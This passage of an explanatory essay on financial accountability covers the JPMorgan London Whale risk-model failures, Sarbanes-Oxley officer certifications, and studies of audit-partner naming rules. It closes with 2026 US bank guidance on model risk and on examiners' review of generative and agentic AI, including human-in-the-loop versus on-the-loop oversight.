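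The people who should have insisted were poorly placed to do so. The office's risk committee met infrequently, and some of its risk managers didn't feel independent enough to challenge the traders. The office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders were building the position. Internal audit found problems with the office's valuation and risk controls, but its report was dated 30 March, when the position was already near its peak.

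The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had been told about the January breaches and the new model that would lower VaR, and the Senate report criticised it for not following up. The bank had also left the portfolio out of material it gave the OCC and later resisted requests for data. Journalists exposed the positions on 6 April after hearing from rival traders. On 10 April, the portfolio lost about $400 million, roughly six times the average VaR that the bank was about to publish.

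JPMorgan used at least four VaR models for these derivatives between January 2012 and April 2013, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013). Frequent changes make it hard for outsiders to tell whether reported risk fell because the bank sold positions or because it changed the model. A simple remedy is to run the old and new models side by side for several months and show both figures to everyone who uses them.

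### What chief executives and finance chiefs certify

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every US-listed company to personally certify its annual and quarterly reports. JPMorgan's chief executive and chief financial officer certified the quarterly report that the bank filed on 10 May 2012, which overstated its profit.

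The act contains two certifications. Under section 302, each officer states that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's position. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and state that they have evaluated these controls. They confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud involving management. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring a civil case over a false certification.

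Section 906, a criminal provision, requires the officers to certify that the report meets the legal requirements and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects. An officer who certifies a report knowing that this is untrue faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. For a wilful false certification, the maximum is $5 million and 20 years.

Both provisions depend on what the officer knew, just as a lawyer's signature on a court filing depends on what the lawyer did to check it. A chief executive can't recalculate the value of thousands of derivatives, and the law doesn't require it. But unlike most signature requirements, section 302 makes officers answerable for a system of checks as well as a document. After correcting its profit, JPMorgan concluded that there had been a material weakness in its valuation controls at the end of March. In 2013 the SEC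 fined the bank $200 million for poor controls, and the bank admitted the facts. The SEC brought no case against either officer over the certifications.

The knowledge requirement also makes prosecution difficult. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the act. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over the fraud there, and several testified that Scrushy had known about it, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

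Many companies collect certifications from division heads and local finance managers before the chief executive and chief financial officer sign. These managers confirm that their own figures are right and list any exceptions. The act doesn't require these sub-certifications, but they are a sensible way to find out what managers know. Suppose a company has 80 such managers, and each has an independent 2% chance in a given quarter of knowing about a serious problem that the chief executive doesn't. In about 80% of quarters, at least one of them will know about such a problem.

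The chain is useful only if those managers write it down. A form that requires only a signature encourages each person to rely on the signatures below theirs. If the person at the bottom accepts a wrong valuation, everyone above certifies it in good faith, and 80 signatures provide no more evidence than one. It would be better to ask each manager to name the largest judgment in their figures, the evidence for it and anyone who disagreed. At JPMorgan, an honest answer in March 2012 would have included the gap between the traders' prices and the midpoints.

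Investors' reactions give mixed evidence on whether certification is worth much. In the summer of 2002, just before the act took effect, the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?*, found no sign that the stock market reacted to certification. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York looked only at large bank holding companies and found that their shares rose when the chief executive certified. Banks' accounts are especially hard for outsiders to judge, which could explain the difference. Share prices reflect investors' beliefs and can't show whether officers checked anything before signing.

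### Does naming the audit partner improve audits?

An outside accounting firm also signs. In Britain and the United States, it long signed only in the firm's name, so the public did not know which partner had led the audit. Regulators thought partners would be more careful if investors knew who they were, and the two countries changed their rules at different times and in different ways.

In Britain, the lead partner has had to sign the audit report in their own name for financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008. By law, signing doesn't expose the partner to additional civil liability, so they mainly risk their reputation. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared audits of British companies before and after the change. Abnormal accruals fell. These are the part of reported profit that neither cash flow nor normal business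 activity explains, and they can be a sign of manipulation. Fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target, auditors qualified their opinions more often, and audit fees rose. These results are consistent with partners doing more work and giving way to clients less often.

But the change coincided with the financial crisis. Because companies were collapsing, auditors might have become more cautious in 2009 even if partners had not had to sign. Carcello and Li also compared the British companies with companies in other countries, which makes the result more convincing, but the comparison removes the effect of the crisis only if the crisis affected auditors similarly in each country.

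The United States requires audit firms to disclose the lead partner's name, but does not require the partner's personal signature. Since 31 January 2017, firms have had to name the partner on Form AP, a publicly searchable filing with the audit regulator. In *What's in a Name?* (2019), Cunningham, Li, Stein and Wright compared the change in audits subject to the new rule with the change in several control groups over the same period. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect all the groups. Suppose an indicator of doubtful accounting falls from 10% to 8% among companies with newly named partners. A before-and-after comparison shows a fall of two percentage points, but if the indicator also falls from 10% to 8.5% in the control group, only half a point can be attributed to the rule.

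Cunningham and colleagues found little evidence that naming partners had improved audits or raised fees. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) studied the Dutch signature rule and also found no clear improvement in audit quality.

The British and American results may both be right. Signing an opinion could affect a person more than having the firm enter their name on a form. American partners also already faced pressure from regular inspections, and their firms and clients had always known who they were, so publishing the name added little. The American study covers only the period soon after the change, while a reputation takes years to form. Still, the positive result comes from the setting with the most disruptive background events, and the study designed to account for such trends found almost no effect. A company or regulator shouldn't expect a large improvement from adding a name alone.

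All of these studies also use indirect measures. Nobody planted known errors in company accounts and counted how many the auditors caught, so the studies can't show what share of errors auditors missed before or after the change.

### US guidance on models and generative AI

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve (in letter SR 11-7) and the OCC (in a matching bulletin) published guidance on how to check models such as the VaR model that JPMorgan approved in January 2012. They asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to force changes. JPMorgan's Model Review Group was set up to provide this and had the independence to do so, but it lacked the data and apparently the time.

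The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued as letter SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the same text. The guidance still covers testing, validation, monitoring and governance, but it lets banks adapt the work to the risk a model poses. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

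The new text is also weaker. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it contains no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. A risk manager who wants to delay a profitable model can therefore no longer argue that the regulator will object if the bank departs from the guidance, though the regulator may still object to an unsafe practice.

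The guidance defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic calculations "such as those found within spreadsheets". JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it applied statistical theory. But its worst known error was a division in a spreadsheet, so a bank that validated the theory without checking the arithmetic would miss the same kind of error.

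The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because the regulators consider them too new and changeable. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage these tools under the general rules on risk. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to work out the details themselves. The regulators promised to ask the industry for information on AI, but on 9 July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

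By June, regulators were asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group of state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

On 4 November the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for the agency's examiners. Following an executive order, the US government now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so the term doesn't imply that banks are using anything superhuman. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. It sets no requirements, and banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom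 America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Bank managers will surely still read it, because it lists what an examiner may ask.

The main idea of OCC (2026) is to match the strength of the checks to the damage a failure could do, not to how advanced the technology is. It gives the example of a simple rule-following agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This approach corrects a weakness in the April definition, which doesn't count a simple rule-based program as a model.

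The framework also distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a human "in the loop" approves each output before the bank uses it, while a human "on the loop" watches the system and can step in. The choice may depend partly on volume, which is realistic. If an agent makes 5,000 payments a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, approving them all takes about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A bank that assigns two people to approve them all cannot properly check most of them, and would do better to have those two examine the largest payments and a random sample of the rest.

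The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and states in a footnote that the content "has been reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". The footnote doesn't name that person or describe the review, although a senior official, James Gallagher, signed the bulletin that introduced the framework. If a bank recorded its own oversight in those words, an examiner couldn't tell whether the reviewer had checked the facts or only the wording.
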